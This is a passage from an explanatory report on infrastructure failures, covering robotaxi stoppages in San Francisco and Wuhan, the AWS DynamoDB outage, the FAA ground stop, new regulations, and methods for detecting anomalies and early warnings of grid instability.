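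On 18 November 2026 a storm brought San Francisco its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. The hazard this time was water on the road, which a blackout marker does not address. Waymo had followed the forecast and put fewer cars on the road beforehand, and it suspended service at about 11 am. The mayor said at least five cars still got stuck on flooded streets. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that one passenger's car stopped at a flooded intersection and that remote staff needed half an hour to move it into the right-hand lane.

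Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May after some drove into flooded roads in Texas. Another did the same in Atlanta after the software update, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). For the next storm, on 23 November, Waymo stopped its San Francisco service at 4 am, before the worst of the weather, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

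Five stranded cars are far fewer than 63, and Waymo was much quicker to take its cars off the road. Its managers seem to have become more willing to stop the service. But storms are forecast, unlike substation fires, so the floods did not show whether Waymo would respond quickly to a failure it had not expected.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At around 9 pm, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that driverless taxis had stopped in the road. About 100 cars run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had stopped, some on elevated ring roads without traffic lights. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* describes passengers who were afraid to get out because their car was in a middle lane with traffic passing on both sides. Some stayed inside for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in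 The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The police reported no injuries.

One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an employee, who blamed a network fault and told the passenger to get out.

*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform. The loss triggered the cars' safe state, the fallback for when a system cannot continue normally, which in this case meant stopping where they were. The article also reports several rear-end collisions in which drivers could not avoid the stopped cars.

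This explanation matches what the employee told the passenger, but the police mentioned only a system malfunction. Baidu had not published the cause or its remedies by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The company suspended the Wuhan service the day after the stoppage and resumed it in August, but only in some outlying districts.

If the reported cause is right, the Wuhan incident was a common-mode failure, and a larger remote staff would have made no difference. The cars lost the connection that remote assistance depends on, and the first sign of trouble was that they had stopped. In San Francisco, the cars could still reach the remote agents but had to wait in a queue for help.

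### Safe for one car, unsafe for a fleet

A car whose software cannot reliably interpret its surroundings is usually safer stopped than moving. It can no longer run into anyone, other drivers can go around it, and a crew can collect it. This assumes that other traffic keeps moving, which may not be true when many cars stop at the same time.

Suppose a city has 1,000 intersections and an ambulance has to cross 20 of them. If one robotaxi has stopped at a random intersection, the chance that it is on the ambulance's route is 2%. With 60 robotaxis stopped at 60 different intersections, the chance of meeting at least one is about 70%, and the detour may be blocked as well. Retrieval also takes longer when many cars stop at once. If a crew needs half an hour to remove one car, ten crews need five hours to remove 100, or longer if they get caught in the resulting traffic jam.

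Where a car stops also matters. Engineers call the safe state of an automated car its minimal risk condition, and Smith has argued for four years that the industry's definition needs a minimum standard. If a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs in level 3, which requires a person ready to take over. Companies advertise their robotaxis as level 4, which does not require one.

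Pulling over is better than stopping at once, but only a car that can still drive can reach the roadside. If the brakes or sensors have failed, stopping at once may be the only choice. A lost connection doesn't damage the brakes or sensors, so the car could normally continue to the next exit or side street. Using the same response for both kinds of fault is simpler to design and test, and it does little harm as long as cars lose their connections one at a time.

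A fleet as a whole also needs a safe state. In November, Waymo's was to stop taking passengers before the storm arrived, much as air traffic managers hold flights on the ground. Once the cars are on flooded or dark streets, the company has fewer good options.

### New rules in California and China

Under California's 2018 rules, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. The DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that it may now limit a fleet's size and restrict where, how fast and in what weather the fleet operates. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can close an area to automated vehicles, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. Remote staff must meet new standards for licences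 and training. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The rule on calls addresses the hour the city employee spent on hold. The two-minute rule may be hard to follow when it is needed, because a car stuck in gridlock cannot leave, however quickly the company instructs it to.

Companies must also report what the DMV calls immobilizations, including how long each lasted and whether several of the company's cars were immobilized at once. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines an immobilization as a stop in a live traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, in person or remotely. More than 1,500 of the 1,593 stops in the blackout would not count, because those cars drove on by themselves. The Public Utilities Commission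 collects figures on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo normally claims confidentiality for its own. A regulator that relied only on the DMV's figures could miss a growing queue of requests until the queue left cars stranded.

In November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in every state where it operates. Its cars could still carry passengers on other California roads, which a permit suspension would have prevented.

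China approved a mandatory safety standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. 凤凰网 reports that under a June 2026 draft, the car's own system must handle the situation when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, and may not leave it to remote staff. According to 内蒙古新闻网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), the final standard specifies when a car must begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre and how to carry it out, and it requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver. This suggests that a car should not stop in the middle lane of a ring road because it has lost its connection. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* lists a Baidu subsidiary among the companies that helped to draft the standard.

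The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Markey has announced a bill covering where remote staff work, their qualifications, connection delays and what companies must report. His office's report emphasizes the connection delay, which is about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American agents and 250 for those in the Philippines. The difference could matter for someone driving a car remotely, but it hardly matters for advising a stationary car. The four-minute wait in the queueing example is about a thousand times as long as the longer of these delays. A rule on how quickly companies must answer during a surge would do more than one on connection delay to prevent another evening like the one in San Francisco.

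### More people or fewer requests

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She told Reuters, in a report carried by Cyprus Mail, that remote staff are meant to be there when the system does not respond as it should. Koopman called the blackout a warning shot and said an earthquake would have been a problem. He and Cummings both want companies to meet extra conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

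Riggs, by contrast, thinks that the cars could have cleared the jams if Waymo had let them cross without confirmation, and that people will have to trust the machines in an emergency.

The arithmetic supports Riggs where engineers already understand the situation. At the assumed 30 seconds per request, Waymo would need 100 agents to keep up with 200 requests a minute. If an earthquake produced 1,000 requests a minute, it would need 500 agents, 470 of whom would be idle on an ordinary day. If the software sent a tenth as many requests, the existing 70 agents could handle the remaining 100 a minute. Software like this would also keep working as the fleet grows, while a fixed number of agents would fall behind.

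Asking for fewer confirmations could keep cars from blocking lanes while they wait, but it could also let a car wrongly enter a dark intersection and hit someone. Waymo says its cars confidently recognise dead signals in most contexts, so an agent's check is presumably most useful in the rest. The school bus case shows that agents can also be wrong, so removing a confirmation does not always make the car less safe. Companies could compare the two risks using their records of how often agents overrule the software and how often they are right to do so. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose even how often their staff intervene.

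Neither approach works well for a situation that is new to the whole fleet, because engineers cannot prepare the software for it and it may produce more requests than any affordable staff could answer. The remaining option is to have fewer cars on the road. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors its remote staff's workload and makes fewer cars available, or calls in more people, when the workload gets too high. In the queueing example, a company would have less than seven minutes to do this before 400 cars were waiting and the queue began to sustain itself. Cars returning to the depot must still cross the dark intersections, so the company has to start recalling them while its agents can still keep up.

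## Cloud and air traffic networks: diagnosis and recovery

Waymo's managers had five hours in which they could have taken cars off San Francisco's streets, but a computer network can fail so fast that the damage is complete before anyone sees an alarm. Operators can then only find the cause and restore service. In October 2025, AWS engineers took 50 minutes to find the cause of an outage but more than 14 hours to recover from it. In November 2026, US air traffic managers halted departures across the country before anyone knew what was wrong.

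### An empty address record

AWS rents computing power and software services to other companies. One of these services is a database called DynamoDB, which many other AWS services also use. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the database's internet address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which change as machines fail or are added, so AWS uses software to update them.

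AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes two programs that share this job. The Planner regularly produces a new set of addresses, called a plan, and the Enactor writes the plan into the records. AWS ran three independent copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. On 19 October 2025, two of the copies interfered with each other in a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of two programs.

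1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it. It had to retry several updates and fell far behind.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans. The second Enactor picked up one of these and quickly applied it to every record.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record for northern Virginia and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and the result was now out of date.
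5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the record lost all its addresses.

DynamoDB's servers were still there, but programs could no longer find them. Without the clean-up, the mistake would probably have been minor, because DynamoDB would have used an outdated set of addresses until an Enactor applied the next plan.

The next plan should also have filled the empty record, but deleting a plan that was in use had left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply any plan. Running three copies did not help because all three relied on the damaged information. AWS had designed this automation to recover from many kinds of problems by itself, but engineers had to repair this one by hand. AWS switched off both programs worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add safeguards.

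### Tools that fail with the system

The record became empty at 11:48 PM Pacific time, and new connections failed immediately. There was effectively no time to prevent the outage, so the speed of the response could affect only how long it lasted.

Engineers first had to work out which of many failing services was the source. Within eight minutes, customers were having trouble running code, managing data warehouses, signing in and handling call-centre calls. AWS dates the first errors in two dependent services slightly earlier than DynamoDB's, so looking for the first service to fail could have misled an engineer. By 12:38 AM, engineers had traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records.

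The engineers needed another hour and 47 minutes to restore all the records. The database failure had disabled some of their own tools, and the ones needed for the rest of the recovery did not work until temporary fixes repaired them at 1:15 AM.

Customers had a similar problem. Some could not sign in to the console they use to manage their servers, and they might have needed the console to move their work elsewhere. They also could not report problems through the support centre, although it had switched to another region as designed. A system that holds account information was sending the centre invalid responses, so the centre locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the centre to bypass that system if it failed to respond, but not if its responses were invalid.

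Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 was a more extreme case. By the company's account, a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected its data centres from one another, and a bug in a checking tool kept the tool from blocking the command. Facebook's DNS servers could no longer reach the data centres, so they automatically withdrew the routes that let the rest of the internet reach them. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unavailable for about six hours. The engineers' usual remote access ran over the failed network, the separate emergency access was also down, and many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them.

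A company can reduce this risk by keeping emergency tools that share nothing with the system they repair. This is difficult because the tools also need logins, addresses and network connections. Facebook had built a second way to reach its systems before its outage. A shared dependency causes no trouble in normal operation, so engineers may not discover it until an outage.

### Restarts that cause a new overload

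After DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 AM, a second failure became apparent in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. Servers that were already running had worked throughout the night, but customers could not start new ones.

AWS runs these virtual servers on physical machines. A management system holds a lease on each machine, which is a temporary record that the system is in charge of that machine. To keep the lease, the system has to check the machine every few minutes. The check uses DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since 11:48 PM, and AWS does not place new virtual servers on a machine without a lease.

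When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to renew all the expired leases at once. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. This was a metastable failure because the overload continued after the database had recovered.

The size of the backlog can determine whether the system recovers. Suppose it handles 100 lease requests a second, and a request expires after 300 seconds in the queue. When a request expires, the machine that sent it immediately sends another, but the system still takes as long to process the expired request as a live one. If 50,000 machines need leases, the system grants 30,000 in the first 300 seconds. It spends the next 200 seconds on the 20,000 expired requests, which leaves 100 seconds to grant some of the new ones before they expire too. Continuing this way, it grants every lease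 in less than 14 minutes. If 70,000 machines need leases, 40,000 requests expire in the first 300 seconds. The system spends 400 seconds processing them, by which time all their replacements have expired, and it never grants another lease.

The remedy is to empty the queue and then admit fewer requests at a time. In the example, each batch of 25,000 would take 250 seconds, and all 70,000 machines would have leases in less than 12 minutes.

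AWS engineers eventually did something similar, but they had no established procedure for this failure. They tried several measures cautiously, which made sense because customers' existing servers were still running and a careless step might have stopped them. At 4:14 AM, after taking an hour and 49 minutes to find a remedy, they limited incoming work and began restarting selected parts of the management system, which cleared its queues. By 5:28 AM, an hour and 14 minutes later, the system had leases on every machine.

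A faster repair of DynamoDB might have prevented the collapse, because fewer leases would have expired. If the 70,000 leases in the example expired at a steady rate over the two hours and 37 minutes before engineers restored the records, restoring the records 45 minutes sooner would have left 50,000 expired leases. The management system would then have recovered on its own. The 50 minutes that AWS engineers spent on diagnosis may therefore have prolonged the outage for customers by much more than 50 minutes.

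Each repair also sent a backlog of work to another system. New virtual servers began launching at 5:28 AM, but many had no network connection because the system that distributes network settings had hours of changes to process. That system returned to normal at 10:36 AM. Engineers then had to lift the limits they had imposed during the night, which were causing some customers' requests to fail. They did so gradually between 11:23 AM and 1:50 PM.

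Facebook's engineers also expected problems when their network came back. Power use at the data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and the sudden return of all users could have endangered the electrical systems and the software. The engineers brought services back gradually, as they had practised in drills that took a whole data centre or region offline. They had never rehearsed the loss of the entire network, but they had learned from the drills how to manage the returning load. AWS is now adding a test of how its server management system recovers.

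### Health checks that removed healthy machines

The third failure affected load balancers, which spread incoming requests across many servers. An automatic health check tests the load balancers and the servers behind them, and takes them out of service if they fail. Normally, this keeps customers from reaching a broken machine.

On the morning of 20 October, new servers were entering service before their network settings had arrived. Some healthy machines failed a health check and then passed the next one, so they repeatedly left service and returned. The extra work slowed the checking system, and the delays triggered a larger automatic response that moved traffic away from whole groups of data centres. Applications without enough capacity in the other groups began to return errors.

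The errors began at 5:30 AM, and AWS monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off the automatic removals, which returned all the healthy machines to service and ended the errors. They left the removals off for another four and a half hours, until EC2 had recovered. If a group of data centres had actually failed in that time, the load balancers would not have moved traffic away from it automatically.

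The health checks could not distinguish a broken machine from a healthy one that the network could not yet reach. A person can tell the two apart by considering how likely it is that so many machines broke at once. Facebook's DNS servers had the same weakness in 2021, when each server withdrew because it had lost its connection, and all of them withdrew together. AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

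The outage officially ended at 2:20 PM, more than 14 hours after it began, although engineers were still repairing some data warehouses the next morning. DynamoDB itself had been unavailable for less than three hours.

### A new router in Arkansas

On Friday 13 November 2026, L3Harris, the US company that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The work was part of a move from copper lines to optical fibre. A flood of messages soon spread from the site through the network.

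Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) gives the rate as about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That is at most 250 a second, a light load for most modern equipment, but it overwhelmed the FAA's older routers. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude aircraft. The trouble sometimes affected backup lines as well as main ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop* (2026). In a recording described in AviationPros' *FAA Issues Nationwide Ground Stop Due to ‘Extraordinary Circumstances’*, a Chicago controller reported losing every radio frequency and the software for handing aircraft to other controllers.

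WOKV's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* puts the first instability at 3:36 PM Eastern time and the order to halt all departures at 3:54 PM, 18 minutes later. The FAA puts the halt at about 3:30 PM, so the exact delay is uncertain. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all landed safely. Flights resumed at 8:15 PM.

Finding the source took hours. *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, credits an FAA employee with helping to trace the trouble to El Dorado. A radar site in Amarillo, Texas, was also sending too much traffic. When L3Harris blocked both sites, the network stabilised. The FAA then switched off a broadcasting function on the routers where the trouble had started and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones.

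Managers could halt departures knowing only that radar and radio had become unreliable, and L3Harris could restore the network once it knew where the messages came from. But preventing a repeat requires knowing why the routers sent those messages, which the companies and the government still disagreed about three weeks later.

### Why a ground stop needs no diagnosis

FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the agency knew only, at the time, that the system was overloaded and that its failure would put lives at risk, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026). That was enough to justify a ground stop, an order that keeps aircraft from taking off.

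The order reduced the number of aircraft that needed the failing network. It did not affect the routers, because their messages did not depend on how many aircraft were flying. Suppose every flight lasts two hours and departures are evenly spaced. With 3,500 aircraft in the air, 1,750 must be taking off every hour. If departures stop, 1,750 aircraft are still flying after one hour and none after two. A network that could safely support only half the usual traffic would have enough capacity after an hour, whatever was wrong with it. If managers had spent that hour looking for the cause before stopping departures, another 1,750 aircraft would have taken off.

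AWS engineers also cut demand by limiting incoming work at 4:14 AM. This helped fix the failure because the queue of work was itself the problem, whereas the ground stop only gave technicians time to find a fix.

A ground stop works because an aircraft that has not taken off is already safe. The 3,500 aircraft in the air still needed radio and radar to land, which is a strong reason to order a stop while both still partly work. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, described the failure as intermittent rather than complete. If managers had waited for a complete failure, the ground stop would have helped the aircraft in the air much less.

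Cutting demand can make a failure worse, as it did in Spain in 2025, when disconnecting customers raised a voltage that was already too high. Cutting demand also harms the people who lose the service. In the November ground stop, airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*, and the government mobilised its disaster agency so that patients would not miss lifesaving medication. The FAA limited the harm by letting emergency, police and military flights continue.

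According to Bedford, Duffy told the FAA team to do what it needed to do if it was not 100% sure that flying was safe. This instruction put the burden of proof in the right place for an emergency, because managers who must first prove that flying is dangerous need a diagnosis, and they may not get one for hours. Nobody could run an airline system by following the rule literally, since complete certainty is never available. In practice, the FAA uses nationwide ground stops sparingly, and this was only the third in 25 years.

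### What the FAA and the companies dispute

Bedford gave the FAA's preliminary account at the House hearing, and Duffy testified to a Senate subcommittee a day later. Bedford said that an L3Harris technician first tried and failed to install the router on 21 October, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. He said that when the technician returned on 13 November, a fault in the main fibre line kept the router from configuring itself properly, and the technician forced the installation through. Duffy said the router itself was sound and put more emphasis on how L3Harris had set it up and positioned it, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

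L3Harris (2026) instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper, the maker of the new router, rejects that explanation. Cisco, which made the older ones, also rejects it, according to an internal analysis that the Wall Street Journal obtained.

| Party | Explanation of the flood |
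|---|---|
| Bedford, FAA | A bad installation on a faulty fibre line, which flooded a backup copper line |
| Duffy, Transportation Department | L3Harris configured and placed the router so that messages circulated endlessly |
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible |
| HPE | Its device worked as the installer had configured it |
| Cisco | L3Harris enabled a broadcasting function on routers at the edge of the network, where it did not belong |

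These explanations overlap. A misplaced broadcasting function, triggered by a faulty line, could have sent messages that the older routers could not handle. A router that L3Harris had installed at the Amarillo site a few weeks earlier also had problems, which suggests that the fibre fault in Arkansas was not the whole cause. Duffy and Cisco both maintain that the two types of router can work together if a contractor integrates them properly, so even a real incompatibility would not clear L3Harris of responsibility.

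L3Harris has asked a manufacturer, which it did not name, to change its software. In a statement quoted by Burke (2026) in *L3Harris Technologies*, HPE denied that the request concerned its device. Sources told The Wall Street Journal that the manufacturer was Cisco.

All of these parties have something at stake. L3Harris billed the FAA $950 million in the 2026 fiscal year and now faces an investigation. On the evening of the failure, Duffy, who is seeking $50 billion to modernise air traffic control, blamed old equipment and said that none of the newly upgraded technology was involved. But the trouble began when L3Harris connected a new router. The old equipment made the network vulnerable, but it had carried the traffic until then.

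Officials point out that L3Harris had installed the same devices at least 68 times without trouble. But even if one installation in 100 caused a failure like this, independently of the others, there would be about an even chance of 68 in a row going well. The FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, which at that rate would produce about 36 such failures.

### Who was watching the network

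Bedford has insisted that an FAA technician monitored the installation and that someone assessed the risk beforehand. Sources told CNN the technician was there only to unlock the door, according to Scripps News' *Sources dispute FAA’s account of oversight before nationwide ground stop*. The technicians' union agrees with the sources and says nobody asked any of its members to assess the risk. In March 2025, the FAA had stopped requiring contractors to request permission for such work. They now only notify the agency, which has a handful of staff to review thousands of notifications.

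A stricter process might not have stopped the work. When a senator asked why L3Harris was doing the work on a busy Friday afternoon, Duffy said his department had considered the site too remote to affect air traffic much, as KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control system disruptions* reports. An official who could refuse permission would probably have relied on the same judgment. But a technician who knew what the contractor was doing could have told the FAA where to look once the trouble began.

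Duffy also testified that L3Harris lacked adequate equipment to monitor its network, and Cisco concluded that slow detection had prolonged the failure. L3Harris says its operations centre is fully staffed around the clock. Duffy accused the company of withholding its logs from that day, but L3Harris says FAA officials began reviewing them at its headquarters on 14 November. On 2 December, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and to audit the FAA's oversight of it.

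In November 2009, a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor had already disrupted the same network, delaying or cancelling hundreds of flights. According to the Hindustan Times report, the FAA's investigation found that a system meant to warn engineers of overloaded routers had failed, much as the alarm software in Ohio had six years earlier.

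## Monitoring that can detect unfamiliar failures

The warning systems that failed in Ohio in 2003 and on the air traffic network in 2009 were designed for problems engineers already understood. An ordinary alarm compares one measurement with a fixed threshold. Someone has to choose both in advance, so the alarm covers only failures that somebody imagined. In Spain in 2025, an alarm set at the main grid's voltage limits would still have been silent a minute before the collapse.

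Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, measured how much limit alarms miss. Blakely imitated attacks at four levels of severity by altering recorded readings from a test plant that circulates liquid sodium. The alarms never went off falsely, but across eight types of disturbance they typically flagged none of the altered readings at the three milder levels and only 11% at the most severe. Limit alarms can also miss accidents, because readings can stay within the limits during an accident too.

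Operators need less foresight if they instead look for departures from normal behaviour, slow recovery from small disturbances, contradictions and shrinking reserves, or problems that users experience before the company's own instruments detect them.

### Learning what is normal

An anomaly detector learns from records of normal operation and flags whatever differs from them. It needs no examples of failures, which *Unsupervised Detection of Spatiotemporal Anomalies in PMU Data Using Transformer-Based BiGAN* (2025) notes are scarce and costly to label on power grids.

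A hypothetical power station produces between 100 and 500 MW, and its cooling water leaves at between 15 and 30 degrees, warming steadily as output rises. If the station is producing 120 MW and the water is at 29 degrees, both readings are within their limits. But a model trained on how the two normally vary together predicts about 16 degrees at that output, and the 13-degree gap is the anomaly score. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, which engineers usually set so that only a small share of normal readings would exceed it. This method can detect the effects of a blocked pipe or faulty pump even if nobody anticipated that fault.

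*Generative Modeling and Decision Fusion for Unknown Event Detection and Classification* (Hu and Cheng, 2025) presents a detector for power grids and tests it on a type of event left out of its training. The detector takes five seconds of voltage, current and frequency readings from one sensor. One neural network compresses the readings and tries to reconstruct them, and another scores how realistic the reconstruction looks. Both networks were trained only on normal readings, so their errors rise when something abnormal happens. The detector repeats this every second for each sensor, then searches a full minute of results for a run of abnormal ones.

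A separate classifier, trained on labelled events, identifies the type of event. Its accuracy was 98.1% on familiar types alone, but 81.9% when Hu and Cheng added the new type. Only 10.6% of the new events ended up in a category of their own. Hu and Cheng raised that share to 66.7% by combining the two programs, so that the software reports an unknown event when the detector finds something abnormal and the classifier recognises nothing. If the classifier does recognise something, the software keeps its label, so an unfamiliar event that resembles a familiar one still gets the familiar name, which could lead an operator to follow the wrong procedure.

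The same weakness appears outside power grids. In one test in *IMPACT* (2026), a detector trained on examples of one kind of anomaly scored 97% on that kind and 61% on others, where guessing scores 50%. The paper's method, designed to handle both, scored nearly 100% on the kind it was trained on and 76% on the others.

### From simulators to real plants

Detectors that do well on simulated data often do much worse on data from real plants. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) compared 30 detectors in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found and has a maximum of 1. The average score was 0.859 on a standard simulation of a chemical process and 0.532 on data from a small distillation plant, where no detector scored above 0.718.

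The real faults developed gradually, and the plant's sensors were 5 to 20 times noisier than the simulated ones. Automatic controllers also masked some faults, including the leaking tank. Hartung and colleagues therefore want detectors to monitor the controllers' actions as well as the quantities they control. The position of the inlet valve would have revealed the leak an hour before the tank's level did.

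Tests have produced conflicting results about which detectors work best. In Hartung and colleagues' tests, the best neural networks scored higher on average than the best classical statistical methods (0.624 versus 0.562). Blakely found the reverse on the sodium plant, with thresholds set to allow false alarms on 0.1% of normal readings. At the second-mildest level of disturbance, the best classical method flagged nearly every altered reading in seven of nine disturbances, while no neural network flagged more than 12% in any of them.

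Blakely made the disturbances by altering old recordings, which may explain part of the difference. The sodium plant's controllers never responded to these disturbances, whereas real controllers were masking the faults in the distillation plant. The sodium plant had also been running steadily almost all the time, and Blakely expects neural networks to do better on plants that often start, stop or change what they produce.

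Each detector also misses certain failures because of what it calculates. One that looks for sudden changes did no better than chance when Blakely shifted a reading by a constant amount. It did worse than chance when a sensor froze, because a frozen sensor's readings vary less than a healthy one's. A method that compares levels caught the frozen sensor easily. A company that buys several detectors should therefore check that they measure different things. But every type of detector failed when Blakely replaced live readings with old ones, because the old readings had been normal.

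Normal behaviour changes when a grid adds solar plants or a factory makes a new product, and a detector may then raise false alarms every day. *TARD* (2025) addresses this by separating the settings that operators and controllers choose from the readings that result. If the settings change, the detector adapts to the new conditions instead of reporting a fault. This assumes the new settings are correct, which they were not when AWS's software emptied the address record in October 2025.

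Anomaly detection is most useful early, because once a cascade is under way, nearly every reading is abnormal, and a detector that only flags abnormal readings gives operators little new information.

### Synchronised grid sensors

Hu and Cheng's readings came from phasor measurement units (PMUs), sensors that measure voltage and current at one point on a grid and precisely timestamp each measurement. PMUs also record the phase, which is how far the voltage or current has moved through its cycle at that instant. *Predicting Critical Transitions from Time Series Synchrophasor Data* (Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth, 2012) used 30 measurements a second, while conventional control-room systems typically collect one every few seconds.

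Slow sampling can miss movements that faster sampling would detect. The first grid oscillation in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 repeated every 1.6 seconds. A sensor that reported every 4.8 seconds would have measured every third swing at the same point and shown a steady value. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) would have taken 48 measurements during each swing.

With precisely synchronised clocks, operators can measure the difference in phase between two distant regions of a grid. The clocks must be precise because a full cycle on a 50 Hz grid lasts only 20 milliseconds, so an error of one millisecond shifts the measured phase by 18 degrees. A growing phase difference means that more power is flowing between the regions or that the connection has weakened. If it keeps growing, the regions fall out of step, as Iberia and the rest of Europe did.

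Sensor location also matters, because a few PMUs anywhere on a connected grid can track its frequency, but detecting a voltage problem takes sensors close to it. In the 2025 Iberian blackout, abnormal voltages stayed largely within Spain and Portugal, while the frequency disturbance spread across continental Europe, according to *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026). T&D World reports that the expert panel on the blackout recommended using PMUs to detect oscillations automatically and give early warnings.

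### Slow recovery as a warning

Some systems recover from small disturbances more slowly as they approach a tipping point, beyond which they no longer return to normal. A simple model shows how to measure this:

x(t + 1) = αx(t) + noise

Here x is the distance from normal, α (alpha) is the fraction of a deviation that remains one step later, and the noise has variance σ². In three steps, a deviation of 8 shrinks to 1 if α is 0.5, but only to about 5.8 if α is 0.9.

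Slow recovery also makes the readings vary more, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. Once the variance V has settled, it must be the same from one step to the next, so V = α²V + σ², which gives

V = σ²/(1 − α²)

The variance is 1.33σ² when α is 0.5 and 5.26σ² when α is 0.9. It grows without limit as α approaches the tipping point at 1.

Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues applied this idea to a single stream of PMU data. Their software takes two minutes of measurements, removes slow trends such as the morning rise in demand, and estimates α from how closely each measurement resembles the one before. It also calculates the variance and tests whether both are rising. Two minutes of data contain 3,600 measurements, compared with 30 from a sensor that reports every four seconds. Because neighbouring measurements are alike, having 120 times as many does not provide 120 times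 the information, but it still makes a real change easier to distinguish from chance. Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues tested the method on two small grid models and on data from the blackout of 10 August 1996 in western North America, and concluded that one stream holds substantial information about how close a grid is to failing.

The method requires both measures because the variance can rise for harmless reasons. If α stays at 0.5 and the noise doubles in size, perhaps because gusty wind makes generation more variable, the variance rises from 1.33σ² to 5.33σ². An increase in α from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the variance by almost the same amount, but here the grid is recovering as quickly as before. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show such warning signs but have no tipping point.

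The warning can also come too late. *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues, 2013) found that signs of slow recovery sometimes appeared in its grid models only when the grid was very close to failing, and not in every variable. Voltage variance was a consistently good early sign of voltage collapse, in which voltage falls uncontrollably. *Investigating early warning signs of oscillatory instability in simulated phasor measurements* (2013) found it useful for detecting growing oscillations too. These results come from models, and in the voltage failure in Spain, the voltage rose instead of falling.

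### Failures without slow recovery

A ball in a bowl illustrates which failures come with this warning. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball rolls back more slowly after each nudge, until it doesn't roll back at all. But a hard enough kick can throw the ball out of a deep bowl with no slowing beforehand. Someone can also jerk the bowl away faster than the ball can follow.

Many infrastructure failures are more like the kick. Lightning strikes a line whether or not the grid has been recovering slowly. When a relay disconnects a line, the grid changes instantly, and earlier readings may show no sign of it. In the example of five power lines, the flow would fluctuate in much the same way at 75 units per line as at 79. But if one line is lost, the other four can carry the load if each line was carrying 79 units (98.75 each after the loss), and would be overloaded if each was carrying 81.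 As the flow rises from 75 to 79, the grid comes close to being unable to survive the loss of a line, although it gets no closer to a tipping point in the model's sense.

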